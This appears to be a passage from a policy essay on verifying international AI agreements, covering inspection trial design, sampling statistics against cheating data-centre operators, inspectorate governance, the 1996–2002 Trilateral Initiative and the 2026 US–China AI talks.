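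The final stage should take the longest. The CTBTO requires a new xenon system to deliver 95 per cent of its data over a year before accepting it, and a similar rule would suit network taps. A year in a working data centre would include software updates, broken cables and replaced chips, any of which might set off a false alarm. The staff should also stage a few violations without warning the inspectors, so the trial measures missed violations as well as breakdowns.

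#### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented to show how many checks such a trial might need. Suppose that 1 per cent of a data centre's work is illicit and that inspectors choose 300 pieces of work at random. If each check always recognises illicit work, the chance of catching at least one piece is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Now suppose the data centre is honest, but each check has a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in the same 300 checks is

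1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

If inspectors repeated the 300 checks every month, an honest operator would have a 97 per cent chance of at least one false alarm within a year. A single alarm is therefore not proof of cheating, but inspectors could retest the suspicious record on different machines. If errors in the two tests were unrelated, both tests would wrongly flag a record in only one check in a million, and the yearly chance of a repeated false alarm would be about 0.4 per cent. But if an undeclared software update had caused the first false alarm, the second test would probably repeat it.

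By the same reasoning as for the IAEA's blank swipes, inspectors need about 3,000 checks of honest work without an alarm to be 95 per cent confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1 per cent. A single alarm would require more checks. Computers could complete 3,000 checks quickly, but running them all on one model in one room in one week would provide little evidence about the false-alarm rate in other data centres.

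#### Why a cheat breaks the formula

All these calculations assume that the checks are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect the likely outcome of another, but an adversary will try to make them dependent.

A company could concentrate all its illicit work in one place or period. Suppose it runs a forbidden project on one day in every 100 and does nothing else that day. If inspectors choose a single day at random and take all 300 samples from it, their chance of catching the project is only 1 per cent. Taking 30 samples from each of ten random days raises it to about 10 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance, inspectors have to draw the 300 samples from across the whole period.

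Inspectors should choose which pieces of work to check in proportion to the computing each one used. A company's list might count a large training run as one entry among a million, alongside short answers to customers. If every entry had an equal chance of being chosen, 300 checks would include that run only 0.03 per cent of the time. Weighting the choice by computing makes a large run hard to hide in a long list. Inspectors would need to measure the computing independently, since the company could otherwise report a forbidden run as a small one.

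Checking more records does not help if the company has a trick that defeats every check. If there is a 10 per cent chance that it has found one, the overall chance of detection in the first example falls from 95 per cent to about 86, and cannot exceed 90 however many records the inspectors examine. Inspectors cannot measure that 10 per cent by sampling. A red team that looks for such tricks can only reduce it, and the inspectors can add a second method, such as power metering, that the same trick is unlikely to defeat.

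### Who decides, and who maintains the equipment

At the IAEA, the staff who will use a method write its requirements. AI verification needs someone in that role who does not also sell equipment. Until there is an international body, national AI institutes could write the requirements together. They should start with a claim that an agreement might contain, such as a limit on the size of training runs, and state the error rates they would tolerate. Technology developers could then propose a tap, a meter or a new method.

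A different group should accept the results. The staff of a future body could approve a better tap on their own, while its member governments would decide on anything that gave inspectors new access. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an executive council that would start with just the United States and China. A council that small could act quickly, but if it required unanimity, either member could block a method that might expose its own cheating. The test-ban treaty requires 30 of 51 votes to approve an inspection, so no single member can block one.

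Dues or a fixed charge on the inspected data centres should pay for upkeep. If owners bought and repaired the taps, the inspectors would have to check every spare part for tampering. The body would need its own stock of devices and enough technicians to replace a broken one before the gap in the records became suspicious.

An approved method should repeat some of the gates whenever a hardware or software change could affect its results. In the DiFR experiment, switching to another legitimate software package shifted the results about as much as one of the deliberate errors did. Data centres update their software often, so the body would need a permanent testbed and a quick procedure for small changes. New chips should run alongside the old ones for a while, as new xenon detectors do. A successful attack anywhere should immediately trigger a new review.

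### The Trilateral Initiative, 1996 to 2002

Governments must also be willing to let inspectors in, and no testing programme can make them. The United States, Russia and the IAEA learned this from the Trilateral Initiative, which they began in September 1996 to find a way for the IAEA to check plutonium and highly enriched uranium that the two countries no longer needed for weapons. This was one of the hardest problems in protecting a host country's secrets during inspections. Viktor Mikhailov, who had led the Soviet technical team in Nevada in 1988, helped to start the initiative as Russia's minister of atomic energy.

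Inspectors needed to know that a sealed container really held plutonium from a weapons programme. But a full measurement of its radiation could reveal how a warhead was made, and neither country would allow that. The specialists decided to measure in detail and report almost nothing. Detectors would record the neutrons and gamma rays inside a closed system, and a computer would compare the readings with limits that both sides had agreed:

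1. Does the container hold plutonium?
2. Is the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 low enough for weapons material?
3. Is there more than an agreed minimum mass?

The inspector would see only a green or red light for each answer. An information barrier, made up of hardware and procedures, would hold back everything else. The host had to be sure that no secret got through the barrier, and the inspector had to be sure that a green light reflected a genuine measurement. The computers that would re-run secret AI work raise the same two concerns.

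The partners also worked on inspection procedures and drafted a model legal agreement. In September 2002 they declared their task complete, but neither government put its material under this kind of inspection, and the IAEA never used the method routinely. The three officials who had launched the initiative, Mikhailov, the American energy secretary and the head of the IAEA, had all left office by the end of 1998. Neither country had committed to submit a set amount of material by a set date, so the officials' successors could take no action without breaking a commitment.

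Politics was probably the main reason, though the technology was not entirely ready either. Russian specialists demonstrated an instrument of this type only in 2009, and it was still difficult to prove that such a device contained no hidden switch. The swipe sampling programme, by contrast, had a two-year deadline tied to a conference that governments had to attend, and a Board that could approve its results. An AI programme would have a better chance if governments agreed at the start on a date to decide whether to adopt its results, even if they kept the right to refuse.

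### Before or after an agreement

Supporters of building the tools first think the Trilateral Initiative is the exception. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes JD Vance, the American vice-president, as saying he did not know whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, partly because China might carry on. A reliable way to check whether China had stopped would remove that reason for hesitating. Seismologists had a trial network running when test-ban negotiators needed one, and the treaty would have been harder to write without it. Yet engineers who work before an agreement have to guess what it will require, and a government that dislikes the result can keep asking for improvements.

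A country may also distrust a finished tool that it had no part in making. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum in November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western authors, discuss "mutually trusted R&D", meaning research on verification that both countries could trust. They look at how to turn broad goals into checkable claims, and they divide the possible checks into those based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They accept that the methods vary in maturity and need more research, testing and contact with officials and industry.

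Joint work has a good precedent in 1988, when people on both sides said carrying out the procedures together had built trust. Joint work also shows each side exactly how the equipment works, which helps a side that later decides to cheat. The two countries could limit this danger by designing the equipment together but keeping their red teams separate. Each team would then attack the shared design in private and report that a weakness exists without necessarily explaining how it found it.

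Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted an agreement that could start before delicate equipment is ready. It relies first on finding the chips through supply records, intelligence, reports of electricity use and inspections on demand. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips would come later and reduce the need for visits.

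The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those above 10²². These limits are strict enough to rule out training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which by the paper's estimates took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, four times the maximum. A violation on that scale needs a lot of hardware and is easier to detect than a small change in what an approved data centre does. Guards and inspectors who count machines could therefore do some of the verification that other proposals leave to cryptography.

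IFP objects that crude checks would limit governments to crude agreements. Without better tools, it warns, governments would depend on large-scale inspections or on shutting data centres down, and "pacing" AI development could come to mean pausing it. Scher and colleagues would not see a pause as a defect, since they want to halt progress towards AI that surpasses humans at every mental task. They and IFP disagree mostly about how much other AI work an agreement should protect. Governments that want to restrict only a narrow activity need precise tools, while those prepared to stop most large training runs could start with cruder ones. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

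Others doubt that governments want any limits. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) notes that the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026, with little interest in a new one. AI has so many civilian and military uses that states will be reluctant to accept constraints or reveal what they can do. The article recommends judging the current talks as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce misunderstanding, like the crisis hotline Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Such measures seldom include verification, and states can drop them easily. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing the military information it had promised under one such measure.

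A July analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) concludes that binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now and recommends that the two countries improve AI safety separately but in parallel. On this middle view, verification research is worth some money as insurance, but a large inspectorate would be premature. The sceptics describe present policy more accurately, but their case against research is weaker, because government attitudes can change, as they did after Iraq, much faster than engineers can build and test a new instrument.

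### The US–China dialogue in 2026

The United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026. China announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but the United States made no matching statement at the time, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that the Chinese announcement gave no details of what the talks would cover. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. China's ambassador in Washington spoke more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety.

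A second summit, at the White House in September, produced firmer plans. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November. The governments also agreed to set up a channel for notifying each other of serious AI incidents. In mid-November the channel was still not operating, and senior officials mostly contacted each other directly, according to Reuters reporting relayed by VOA (2026).

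On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the agenda item closest to something that inspectors could check. If both countries tested models in a similar way, each might want proof that the model in use was the one that had passed. IFP wants the American government to use the dialogue for this kind of preparation, including joint guidelines on rapid advances in AI.

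Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. In the Chinese state news agency's more general version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

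TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the agreement. Current AI verification research would be of little use for this. Recomputation might show which model ran and what advice it gave, but not whether an officer considered that advice before giving an order. The agreement is the clearest commitment the two leaders have made on AI, but almost no engineers in the field are working on how to verify it.

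American policy on wider limits on AI is unclear. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cited a Fox News report that Trump had also said both leaders wanted regulations. Three days before the meeting, his government tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

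In early December the two presidents were about to meet for the fourth time that year, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Nobody appears to have reported a separate session of the AI dialogue by then. The two countries' armed forces had more regular contact. Defence officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and a working group on unsafe military encounters met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. Even there, a planned memorandum on preventing accidents was progressing slowly. The AI dialogue does not seem to have a comparable working group, where engineers from both countries could write a shared requirement for a verification method.
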